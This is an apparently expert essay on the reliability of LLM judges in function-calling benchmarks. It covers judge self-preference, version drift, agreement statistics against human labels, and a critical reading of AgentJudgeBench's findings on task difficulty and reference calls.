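Judging is easier with a reference answer, because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* gave judges the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. Among answers that didn't match the reference exactly, it counted how often a judge passed its own answer when six other judges all rejected it. This happened in 0.14% to 0.63% of cases for three models and 5.77% for Llama 3.1 8B. The count doesn't show whether Llama 3.1 8B was just as lenient toward other models' answers, so even the 5.77% may not reflect self-preference.

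Function calls are also short and leave little room for a model's own style. Self-preference is therefore probably small for identifiers and dates, which the judge can check against the reference. It could be larger for place names, where the judge relies on its own knowledge. If GPT-4o believes that Melbourne Airport and Melbourne International Airport are the same place, it may search for the wrong one and then, when acting as the judge, accept that search. None of these studies tested call matching, so the size of the effect in ComplexFuncBench is unknown.

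PluginEval offers a rough check on whether a judge favors models from its own family, because its judge is GPT-5.2 and one of the competitors is GPT-5.4. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of wrong arguments, 17.1% of the requests that needed a call. But it also missed a required call in 33.7% of those requests, which left it fewer chances to get an argument wrong. Among the requests where a model made every required call, GPT-5.4 had wrong arguments in 25.8%, compared with 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the judge favored GPT-5.4, the effect was too small to put it ahead in this second comparison.

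The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being tested. If every strong model is being tested, the builder can have judges from two or more families decide each pair. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. A builder who has already run the benchmark can at least run a second judge on the saved pairs and check whether GPT-4o accepted its own calls more often than the second judge accepted GPT-4o's calls.

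### Fixing the judge's version

Zhong and colleagues give the exact version of GPT-4o they tested, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, but call the judge only "GPT-4o". If another team uses a later version as judge, a model's score could change even if its calls stayed the same.

A judge model may change without the team knowing. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that some vendors' model names are aliases that can switch to a new version. The researchers had 12 judges score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the day changed, and at the end, and found no silent change. This is reassuring for a short experiment but not for a leaderboard that adds models over several years.

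In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured what happens when a newer version of a judge model replaces an older one. They had three pairs of judges score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt.

| Change of judge | Effect on scores | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | higher by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | no clear shift | 39% |
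| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | 59% |

Gemma's average score hardly moved, but the new version picked many proposals that the old one hadn't. Similarly, a new judge for call matching might accept as many calls as the old one but not the same calls, which would help some models and hurt others. The numbers probably don't carry over, because comparing two calls is much less subjective than rating a research proposal.

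Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before switching to a new judge version. For a function-calling benchmark, the builder could collect pairs of function calls with known answers, including many near misses such as `MEL.CITY` and `MEL.AIRPORT`, and run both versions of the judge on them. The pairs should come from the benchmark itself, because a judge that does well on a different test may still fail on the benchmark. The newer Mistral judge could tell good code from bad in a separate test, but it gave nearly every proposal the same score.

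Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a change of judge by either swapping in a smaller model or telling the same model to penalize every error and choose the lower score when unsure between two scores. A benchmark should therefore publish the judge's exact version, full prompt and settings.

Using a fixed model version doesn't make a judge fully consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that results still varied between repeated runs of the same version of Claude Sonnet. Builders can measure this variation by running the judge several times on the same sample of pairs.

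Evaluators should also save every pair with the judge's verdict and reason. The archive for *RENDER* includes stored verdicts and scripts that recalculate the results without calling any model. If a vendor withdraws the judge, evaluators can run its replacement on the saved pairs to find where the two disagree.

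## Testing the judge against human labels

The benchmark's builder can also use the saved pairs to measure how often the judge is wrong, by having people label a sample and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. Zhong and colleagues report no such check of ComplexEval's judge.

### Choosing the pairs

The sample should contain only pairs that reached the judge. Adding pairs that passed ComplexEval's other two tests makes the judge look better without testing it. If the judge agrees with people on 380 of 400 pairs, agreement is 95%. Adding 600 exact matches raises it to 98%, although the judge has made the same 20 mistakes.

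Pairs from the same run, or from versions of the same task, tend to produce the same mistakes. The builder should spread the sample over all 100 original ComplexFuncBench tasks, and treat each original task and its variations as one unit when calculating margins of error.

A random sample may contain few errors, so it helps to label more of the pairs where errors are likely. The builder then has to weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a judge has accepted 9,100 pairs and rejected 900, and the builder has time to label 400, so picks 200 from each group. Each accepted pair in the sample then represents 45.5 pairs, and each rejected pair represents 4.5.

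| Judge's verdict | Pairs labeled | People say equivalent | People say not equivalent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 200 | 193 | 7 | 45.5 |
| Rejected | 200 | 44 | 156 | 4.5 |

With the weights, the judge accepts 98% of correct calls but rejects only 69% of wrong ones, so its main fault is leniency. Without the weights, it appears to accept 81% of correct calls (193 of 237) and reject 96% of wrong ones (156 of 163), so anyone who forgot them would think the judge was too strict and try to fix that instead.

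The 69% is imprecise because it depends heavily on the seven wrong pairs that the judge accepted. With the uncertainty in that count alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 82%. Labeling more rejected pairs would hardly narrow the range, since none of them can be false acceptances. It would be better to oversample accepted pairs that look risky, such as those that a second judge rejects or those whose identifiers or dates differ. The builder still needs to label some ordinary accepted pairs, because two judges can make the same mistake.

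A builder who plans to adjust the judge's prompt should split the labels into two sets, one for improving the prompt and one for the final test. A prompt revised until it gets 200 particular pairs right will usually do worse on new ones.

### Labeling them

At least two people should label each pair independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. A person who sees the verdict first may go along with it.

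Human labelers should have the same information as the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with an Apple benchmark for agents that use tools and read images. Three experts labeled 100 runs after receiving the judge's instructions, the criteria for completing each task, and a record of what had changed in the database. If the experts had known more than the judge, some of their disagreements with it would have come from the information it lacked.

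Giving human labelers the same information as the judge can hide errors caused by missing information. In Ma, Wang and colleagues' car-rental test, the judges rejected the correct vehicle because they saw only a shortened search result. A person who read the same shortened text might well reject it too, which would count as agreement. The builder can find such cases by having someone else check part of the sample against the full record.

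The annotators should answer the same question as the judge, which is whether the two calls are equivalent. The answer can differ from whether the model's call was right. If the pairing algorithm matched a correct call with the wrong reference, the judge should reject the pair. If the reference is wrong, the judge should still accept a call that matches it. Annotators should flag both situations, but the builder should count them separately from the judge's errors.

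Annotators benefit from some practice before they label the main set. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), which tested 54 judge models, first showed annotators worked examples and then gave them a pilot of 350 tasks. They needed 80% accuracy on the pilot to move on to the main set.

The builder should calculate how often the annotators agree before they discuss anything, because this shows how clear the task is. A third person can then settle the disagreements, or three people can label everything and vote. If they still can't decide whether two calls are equivalent, the pair is ambiguous. Reporting the number of ambiguous pairs is better than forcing each one to be labeled equivalent or not equivalent.

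Most benchmark builders can manage this much labeling. Guo and colleagues report that each of their experts took about 2.5 minutes per item to check the final answers in MCP-AgentBench. At that rate, each person would need about 17 hours to label 400 pairs. The real figure could be much lower, because comparing two short calls is usually quicker than checking a long answer.

### A worked example

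Suppose people label a random sample of 400 pairs, and the results are as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say equivalent | 352 | 8 | 360 |
| People say not equivalent | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 364 | 36 | 400 |

The judge agrees with people on 380 pairs, or 95%, but a judge that accepted every pair without reading it would still agree with them on 90%.

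Cohen's kappa accounts for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge gave out the same number of acceptances at random. People call 90% of the pairs equivalent and the judge accepts 91%, so

$$p_e = 0.90 \times 0.91 + 0.10 \times 0.09 = 0.828, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.828}{1 - 0.828} \approx 0.71$$

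The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0. A kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale that Han and colleagues reproduce.

Kappa still doesn't show which way the judge errs. For that, the builder needs two more numbers:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{352}{360} \approx 98\%, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{28}{40} = 70\%$$

The judge passes nearly all correct calls, but it also passes 30% of the wrong calls that reach it. The 95% interval for sensitivity is about 96% to 99%. The interval for specificity is much wider, about 55% to 82%, because the test included only 40 wrong calls. The builder would need about 80 wrong calls to estimate specificity to within ten points either way, and a random sample would need about 800 pairs to include that many.

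Agreement and kappa also change with the mix of pairs, even if the judge doesn't. The following figures are for a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity on three different benchmarks:

| Share of pairs that are equivalent | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.71 |
| 98% | 97% | 0.49 |

On the third benchmark, the judge has the highest agreement and the lowest kappa. Both numbers depend on the benchmark's mix of correct and wrong calls as well as on the judge, so comparing them across benchmarks can be misleading. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that mix, although they will change if the wrong calls on one benchmark are harder to spot. A builder also needs them to correct a model's score for the judge's errors.

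The totals should be broken down by type of argument. Zhong and colleagues' list of parameter types would be a good starting point for ComplexFuncBench. The 400 invented pairs might divide like this:

| What differs between the calls | Equivalent pairs | Of those, accepted | Non-equivalent pairs | Of those, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place names | 160 | 157 | 20 | 9 |
| Dates, times and numbers | 94 | 92 | 8 | 1 |
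| An omitted default | 106 | 103 | 4 | 1 |
| Identifiers | 0 | – | 8 | 1 |

Place names account for nine of the 12 false acceptances. The judge rejected 55% of the wrong place names and 85% of the other wrong values. With only 20 wrong pairs in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but the builder can use it to decide where to collect more pairs. If the pattern holds, the builder can tighten the rule for place names without changing the rest of the prompt.

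Breaking the results down by the model under test is just as important, because a judge that is equally lenient with every model distorts a ranking less than one that is lenient with a single model. This takes many labels. If the 400 pairs came equally from four models, each model would have about ten wrong calls. A specificity of 70% on ten calls has an interval of roughly 40% to 89%, which is too wide to detect any but the most extreme favoritism. The builder therefore has to decide, before drawing the sample, how many wrong calls to label for each model.

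### What benchmarks have reported

In 2023, ToolBench's ChatGPT evaluator agreed with human labels 87.1% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether the evaluator's mistakes were mostly passing failed runs or failing good ones. Three newer papers give more detail, including *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studies when models should use a tool. None of the three tested a judge that compares function calls with references.

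| Study | What people checked | Annotators | Agreement with the judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 60 final answers | three experts | 91.7% | 0.73 |
| Ma, Feng and colleagues, agent | 100 runs | three experts | 86% | 0.71 |
| Ma, Feng and colleagues, simulated user | 100 runs | one | 77% | 0.14 |
| Wu and colleagues | factual claims in 100 responses | three | 92.1% to 99.9% | not given |

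Guo and colleagues took ten answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet from each of their benchmark's six categories. They don't publish the full table of verdicts, but only one table fits their agreement rates and kappas, except that the passes and failures could be swapped. The experts' majority verdict put 51 answers in one group and nine in the other. The judge, o3-mini, agreed on all nine and on 46 of the 51.

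All five of the judge's errors were therefore in the same direction. If the 51 were passes, the judge was too strict and failed five good answers. If they were failures, it was too lenient, and five of the 14 answers it passed were wrong. The published figures fit both cases equally well, but a strict judge would lower the benchmark's scores and a lenient one would raise them.

The sample also seems unusual, because the judge passed either 46 or 14 of these 60 answers but about half of the same model's answers on the whole benchmark. The sample includes only one model, so the study can't show whether the judge treats other models differently.

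Ma, Feng and colleagues publish a table comparing their judge's verdicts with those of human experts. They sampled 20 runs from each of five agents, and a majority of the experts passed 44 of the 100 runs. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 32 of those 44 and two of the other 56. Its sensitivity was therefore 73% (interval about 58% to 84%) and its specificity 96% (about 88% to 99%).

This judge and the one in the worked example both have a kappa of 0.71, but one passes nearly a third of wrong calls and the other fails more than a quarter of successful runs. You can't tell from kappa alone which kind of error a judge makes.

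Ma, Feng and colleagues also compared three other judges with the same labels. The error counts below follow from their published rates.

| Judge | Failed runs passed (of 56) | Successful runs failed (of 44) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2 | 12 | 86% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 10 | 3 | 87% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 84% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 18 | 80% | 0.58 |

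They chose Claude because it had the highest agreement of the three proprietary models and rarely passed a failed run. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to avoid inflated scores. They describe Claude as the most conservative judge, but GPT-5.4 passed just as few failed runs and fewer runs overall. They also say all four judges reached substantial agreement, but GPT-5.4's 0.58 is only "moderate" on the usual scale.

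Claude's and Qwen's agreement with the human labels differs by only one run, so the choice between them depends on which kind of error a builder would rather have. Claude's 86% agreement is probably slightly higher than it would be on new runs, because the same 100 runs were used to choose the judge and to measure it.

The experts agreed with each other 89% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.78, so some of the disagreement with the judge must come from runs that people also found hard to classify. Ma, Feng and colleagues call the judge's 0.71 close to this human ceiling. The comparison is a little generous to the judge because they measured it against the majority label of three experts, which contains fewer individual slips than one person's labels and is easier to agree with.

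They also had the judge score the same GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 runs three times, and each agent's success rate varied by less than two points. The judge is thus fairly consistent, but it could still be making the same mistakes each time.

Another comparison shows why human labels for each agent model matter. When Qwen 3.5-397B scored all the runs, it gave agents from its own family success rates 6.8 points higher on average than Gemini did, and other agents only 1.3 points higher. Ma, Feng and colleagues interpret this as Qwen favoring its family, which is plausible, but Gemini could also have been too strict with the Qwen agents. Human labels could settle this, but only 20 of the labeled runs were by a Qwen agent.

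The benchmark's second judge, which checks whether the language model playing the user behaves plausibly, did much worse. One annotator labeled the same kind of sample and found ten bad simulated users in 100 runs. The judge caught four of them and wrongly flagged 17 of the 90 good ones. It agreed with the annotator on 77% of the runs, while approving every user would have given 90% agreement.

Ma, Feng and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how rare bad users are. That partly explains it, but the judge also missed six of the ten bad users in the sample. They then remove every scenario the judge flagged and report that the ranking of the agents stays the same. If the judge is as inaccurate as it was in the sample, the user was fine in about four in five of the removed scenarios, and most of the bad users are still in the data. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that bad users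 don't affect the results.

The highest agreement in the table comes from the weakest check, in which annotators saw the judge's verdicts and marked whether they agreed. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o split each response into factual claims and look up each claim on the web. Three annotators then reviewed the judge's verdict on each claim and endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts.

The first two annotators approved almost all of the judge's verdicts. Two people approving verdicts at random at the same rates would agree 99.6% of the time, and these two agreed 99.8% of the time. The third annotator objected to 7.9% of the verdicts, but agreed with the others about as often as chance would predict. The endorsement rates don't show whether the judge was nearly perfect and the third annotator was mistaken, or the first two missed most of the judge's errors.

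Wu and colleagues recognize this and call the exercise "a limited validation check". But elsewhere they say they verified that the judge's verdicts are well aligned with human annotations, which is more than the evidence supports. They could have learned more by hiding the verdicts from the annotators, or by mixing in some deliberately wrong ones to see whether the annotators noticed.

Wu and colleagues used a judge with reference answers and no human check for another of their tasks, 314 short questions from the Berkeley leaderboard's web search test, because they considered the answers short and unambiguous. Most function arguments are also short, but some, like "Portland", are ambiguous. Short answers are a good reason to expect fewer errors, and they also make the human check less work.

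### A two-step test of 54 judges

Han and colleagues at Nvidia tested judges on a much larger set of labels than any of these benchmarks has. Their task resembles call matching in that the judge compares an answer with a reference. However, the answers respond to questions, many of them based on retrieved documents, and don't include function calls.

Three annotators scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each judge scored the same answers twice, once with the reference first and once with the answer first, and the two scores were averaged to reduce any tendency to favor whichever text comes first. ComplexEval could similarly swap its two calls and check that the verdict stays the same.

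The first step measures the correlation between the judge's scores and the average human score. A judge needs at least 0.80 to continue, and 36 of the 54 judges passed. Correlation shows whether the judge gives higher scores to better answers, but it doesn't detect a constant bias. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low. Its correlation could be 0.95 even though its kappa would be only 0.45.

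The second step therefore uses kappa. Han and colleagues calculate it between the judge and each annotator separately, then take the average. They compare this with how well the annotators agree with each other:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of annotators. A judge counts as "human-like" if *z* is between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if *z* is above 1. Of the 36 judges that passed the first step, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. The other nine agreed too little with the annotators to be either.

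This test compares the judge with individual people, which is fairer than comparing it with their majority. Mixtral 8x22B had an average kappa of 0.813 with the annotators, who averaged 0.801 among themselves. A judge can agree with individuals more than they agree with each other if it usually gives the most common answer, because it doesn't share their individual slips. Han and colleagues point out that such a judge might also be ignoring subtleties that cause reasonable people to disagree, and that their test can't distinguish the two cases.

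They conclude that correlation alone isn't enough to choose a judge. This is right in principle, as the hypothetical judge shows, but their results provide little evidence for it. The 27 judges that passed the second step are exactly the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the first cutoff from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same judges without calculating kappa.

The cutoff in the second step is also less precise than it looks, because three annotators form only three pairs and the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. Several judges are close to the cutoff. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a *z* of −0.96 and Qwen3-4B failed with −1.26, although their kappas were almost the same, at 0.753 and 0.749.

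GPT-4o, ComplexEval's judge, was one of the nine models that passed the first step and failed the second. Its correlation was 0.818 and its average kappa was 0.728, with a *z* of −1.55. Much smaller open models, including Mistral NeMo 12B, passed both steps. It is harder to agree on partial credit for long answers than on whether two hotel searches match, so GPT-4o may do considerably better on function calls. Rerunning the matching step on AgentSuite's published runs could provide enough pairs to test this.

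## How task difficulty and a visible reference affect the judge

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) at ServiceNow, a business-software company, tested how task difficulty and a visible reference call affect a judge. They had six judges score the same function calls with and without a reference, which gave 321,648 pairs of judgments. The judges' alignment with the study's scoring code fell on harder tasks, and the reference helped only some of the judges.

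### How AgentJudgeBench works

The benchmark has 3,808 synthetic tasks from 15 fields, such as contract management and energy grids. Each task offers 8 to 19 functions, and the reference uses two to five of them. The tasks follow six dependency patterns:

- **Linear** (812 tasks): each call leads to the next.
- **Fan-out** (399): one call feeds several others.
- **Fan-in** (1,049): several calls feed one, as the flight and hotel searches feed the taxi booking in the Melbourne task.
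- **Diamond** (501): the path splits and joins again.
- **Optional enrichment** (823): some calls add detail that the task may not need.
- **Loop-like** (224): part of the work repeats.

Every task comes in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions word the request more vaguely but keep the same reference calls. Three language models checked 198 tasks, and in 94% of them all three agreed that the hard version was harder than the medium one. They all agreed in fewer than 60% that the medium version was harder than the easy one, so the medium results are weaker evidence about difficulty. All three agreed in only 77% of tasks that the hard version still required the same reference calls, so some hard tasks may have more than one right answer.

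Five models wrote calls for these tasks: SmolLM3-3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4. They wrote all the calls at once, with placeholders for values that would come from earlier results, and no function ever ran. Fixed code then gave each answer four scores between 0 and 1, and each judge gave the same four scores as 0, 0.5 or 1. Verma and colleagues measure how closely the two match:

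$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\big(1 - |p_m - \ell_m|\big)$$

Here *p*ₘ is the code's score on measure *m* and *ℓ*ₘ is the judge's.

In one hard task, a user spent $184.73 on a purchase and wants to know how unusual that is, given their normal spending and number of transactions. The reference checks the timing, then the amount, and combines the two results. Llama 3.3 70B made the same three calls but checked the amount before the timing. The judge, QwQ-32B, gave it full marks.

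| Measure | How the code calculates it | Code | Judge | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | subtracts a share for each missing or unexpected function | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter structure | 1 for a call with exactly the expected argument names, 0.5 with extra names, 0 if any are missing, averaged over calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence | share of positions with the same function as the reference | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
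| Coverage | share of the expected functions that the model called | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The alignment is 83%, but the judge is right, because the first two calls don't depend on each other and their order makes no difference. ComplexEval avoids this error by pairing the calls within a step before comparing them. Verma and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but still count such verdicts against the judge in their headline numbers.

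The code's scores for GPT-5.4 may also be too low. GPT-5.4 scored 82.0% on easy tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, scored 96.1%. GPT-5.4 could have made more real mistakes, but it could also have made calls that differ from the reference but work equally well.

### Harder tasks

Alignment fell from easy to medium tasks and again from medium to hard ones for all 30 combinations of judge and tested model. With a reference, the average fell from 88.9% on easy tasks to 80.9% on hard ones. Without a reference, it fell from 90.5% to 78.6%, about 1.5 times as much.

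Verma and colleagues report that, on hard tasks without a reference, all six judges fall between 77% and 82% for four of the five tested models. They call this a structural ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome. In their results, however, all six judges are within that range for only two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4. All six judges were above it for Llama 3.3 70B and below it for SmolLM3-3B, and three were below it for Llama 3.1 8B.

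The judges' instructions suggest a simpler explanation for the clustering. Both versions of the prompt tell the judge to give full marks unless there is a clear structural violation. A judge that always gave full marks, without reading anything, would have an alignment equal to the tested model's average score from the code. That makes a useful baseline:

| Model tested, hard tasks | Always full marks | Six judges, no reference (range) | No reference, half-marks default (average) | With reference (average) |
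|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the six judges were no better than always giving full marks. They did beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, by 5.5 to 8.3 points. (Different ways of averaging over the six patterns can move the figures by up to 1.5 points, so smaller gaps mean little.)

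The baseline also falls with difficulty, from an average of 88.9% on easy tasks to 75.5% on hard ones. Much of the decline without a reference therefore happens because the tested models make more mistakes on harder tasks while the judges keep giving full marks. This leniency is a weakness in a judge, but the instructions encourage it.

When Verma and colleagues made half marks the default, alignment rose by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B, but by no more than 1.0 for the other three models (fourth column of the table). They conclude that task difficulty is the main cause of the ceiling for capable models, and that the prompt matters more for weak ones.

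For all five models, the averages with the half-marks default are within about 0.1 points of the averages with a reference. Taken at face value, these averages mean that changing one instruction helped the judges as much as showing them the answer. The match is surprising enough that someone should check the released verdicts to confirm that the two columns come from different runs.

Alignment also varied with the dependency pattern. With a reference, it was about 92% to 94% on fan-out tasks, where each branch can be checked separately, and 80% to 88% on fan-in tasks. Part of this difference could again come from the sequence score, which penalizes a model for reordering the independent calls at the start of a fan-in task.

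### Showing the judge the reference

Verma and colleagues report that showing the reference lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages leave out the calls written by GPT-5.4. With all five tested models, the losses are 1.2 and 3.6 points. Breaking the effect down by difficulty is more informative:

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +1.7 | +2.4 | +4.5 |
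| GPT-OSS-120B | +1.0 | +2.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −3.1 | −1.3 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.5 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −5.6 | −4.5 | −0.7 |

The numbers are percentage points of alignment gained or lost, averaged over the five tested models. On hard tasks, five of the six judges, including GPT-5.4, did better with the reference. The losses are mostly on easy tasks, where the tested models made few mistakes and usually deserved full marks.

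Gemini's loss comes almost entirely from the sequence score, where its alignment was 64.2% with the reference and 80.4% without it. The paper offers two opposing explanations. The main text suggests that judges mark down calls made in a different order from the reference, even if that order works equally well. But the code also marks these calls down, so a judge that did the same would usually agree with the code more.

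The case studies instead show Gemini giving scores that are too high. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in some cheese, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life, but the model left out the call for shelf life. With the reference, Gemini gave full marks for sequence. Without it, Gemini gave half marks, which was closer to the code's 0.67, but it took marks off for a repeated call and didn't mention the missing one. Another case study seems to contain a scoring error. It gives a coverage score of 0.67 for a reference with two functions, but with two functions the formula can only produce 0, 0.5 or 1.

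Generous scoring can't be the main reason Gemini lost alignment on easy tasks. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 96.1% on these tasks when scored by the code, so a judge that always gave full marks would lose only 3.9 points of alignment. Gemini lost 9.5 points when it could see the reference. At least 5.6 of those points must come from scores lower than the code's, or about four if the averages were weighted differently.

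The wording of the prompts may be part of the cause. The two printed prompts differ in more than the reference, although Verma and colleagues say they are otherwise identical. Without a reference, the judge is told to accept any function that plausibly helps, while with one it is told to check that all required functions are present and to "assume the programmatic judge is the ground truth". The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the reference and these instructions.

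In *From Text to Voice* (2026), which tested voice models on CONFETTI's conversations, judges gave higher scores when they couldn't see the reference call. The increase was statistically significant for both judges on the two models tested this way, but higher scores aren't necessarily less accurate. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which measured judges' accuracy on text tasks, a good reference and a prompt designed to use it raised the average accuracy of 11 open judges from 72.3% to 79.1%, and smaller models gained most.

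A reference helps a judge most when it contains enough information to decide whether the output is correct. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%. When judges checked answers to questions, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%. When they checked summaries for sentences that the article didn't support, a reference summary didn't help (55.2%, compared with 56.5% with no context). With the article alone, the judge reached 76.9%, and adding the reference summary lowered this to about 62% because the judge rejected true sentences that the reference summary didn't mention.

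A reference for a flight's identifier is like the reference answer, since only one value is right. A reference for a whole plan is more like the summary, because a good plan can use different calls or a different order. ComplexEval's judge compares one pair of calls at a time, so its references should be more useful than AgentJudgeBench's if the calls are paired correctly and the annotators have removed the alternatives.

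### Swapping in another task's reference

Verma and colleagues tested how judges use the reference by replacing it with one from another task with the same dependency pattern. They had QwQ-32B and Gemini judge Llama 3.3 70B's calls, and concluded that Gemini anchors to whatever reference it is given, while QwQ ignores a reference that makes no sense.

The conclusion depends on which baseline is right. On hard tasks, the control experiment and the main results give different figures for the correct reference:

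| Judge, hard tasks | Correct reference, main results | Correct reference, control experiment | Wrong reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.5% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 84.6% |

Verma and colleagues don't explain the difference. Chance can't account for it, because both experiments used about 3,764 hard tasks and the margins of error in the main results are about 0.6 points. The main figures are also the same in two other parts of the paper. For both judges, the control experiment has identical figures for the correct and wrong references, so someone may have copied the wrong numbers into the first column.

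If the main results are right, Gemini scored 3.3 points lower on hard tasks with the wrong reference than with the correct one, so the content of the reference mattered. QwQ scored 2.9 points lower, losing nearly all the benefit of the correct reference. On easy tasks, Gemini did slightly better with the wrong reference (92.5%) than with the correct one (90.7%).

"Anchoring" is a strange description of this result. A reference from another task would usually name functions unrelated to the request, so a judge that followed it would reject almost every call and its alignment would fall sharply. Gemini's alignment stayed at 79% or above, so it must have mostly disregarded the wrong reference. The stricter instructions were still in the prompt, which could explain why Gemini did worse than with no reference.

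### Prompt format, temperature, reasoning and pooled judges

Verma and colleagues also changed the judge's settings, usually for only one or two combinations of judge and tested model. The prompt format mattered most. The standard prompt explains each score and how to give it, while a shorter one just asks the judge to assess how well the model did. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama 3.3 70B, alignment was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher with the standard prompt. When QwQ judged SmolLM3-3B, alignment with the standard prompt was 3.9 points higher on easy tasks and 2.4 points higher on medium ones, but 0.8 points lower on hard ones.

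Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, had almost no effect on average alignment. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the average by at most 0.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for another. Individual verdicts could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. Verma and colleagues haven't yet measured how often a judge changes its verdict on the same calls.

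Turning QwQ's reasoning on or off changed alignment by at most 0.3 points across 24 comparisons. These comparisons covered only one judge, which was told to prefer full marks and ignore the values in the calls, so it had little to reason about. Reasoning might still help a judge decide whether two addresses are the same place.

Pooling the six judges didn't help either. On hard tasks, the pool reached 82.5% with the reference and 79.5% without, about the same as the best single judge. Pooling helps when judges make different mistakes, but these judges tended to make the same ones. Without a reference, they gave the same score 92.6% of the time, mostly because they all gave full marks. With a reference, agreement fell to 79.1%, and nearly all the disagreements in the pairs examined closely involved half marks.

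Verma and colleagues also tried Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically to judge. Its alignment was 20 to 30 points lower than that of the general models, and on hard tasks it never exceeded 61.5%.

### What the programmatic score leaves out

The code checks the names of the arguments but not their values. The judges' instructions also forbid them to evaluate values. A hotel search within 50 km would get the same marks as one within 10 km, and a flight to Sydney the same marks as a flight to Melbourne. ComplexEval's judge has to decide whether "NY" means "New York", and AgentJudgeBench doesn't test that decision at all. (Ma and colleagues, who ran the car-rental test, do test argument values.)

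ComplexEval also requires a yes-or-no answer. Verma and colleagues tried converting their three-level scores to this format, but their rule always turned half marks into whichever answer the code favored. A judge could therefore score higher by giving more half marks. GPT-OSS-20B, which gave half marks 26.5% of the time, rose from fifth place to first with 97.0%.

The only check against human judgment covered 120 hard tasks. One annotator per task looked at the code's four scores and marked whether they agreed with them, which tends to inflate agreement.

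| Measure | Annotator agreed with the code |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 92.5% |
| Parameter structure | 82.5% |
| Sequence | 97.5% |
| Coverage | 98.3% |
| All four | 92.7% |

In about 16 of the 21 disagreements over parameters, the model had added an argument that the schema allows but the reference doesn't use. The code took off half a mark for this, and the annotator didn't. Giving full credit for every such argument in the dataset would change each judge's alignment by less than 0.1 points, so this flaw in the code has little effect on the ranking.

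Verma and colleagues then replaced the disputed scores with the annotators' and recalculated the judges' alignment. GPT-OSS-120B came first with 79.4%, and they recommend it to anyone who cares most about human opinion. QwQ, which had led under the code's scores, fell to 74.3%.

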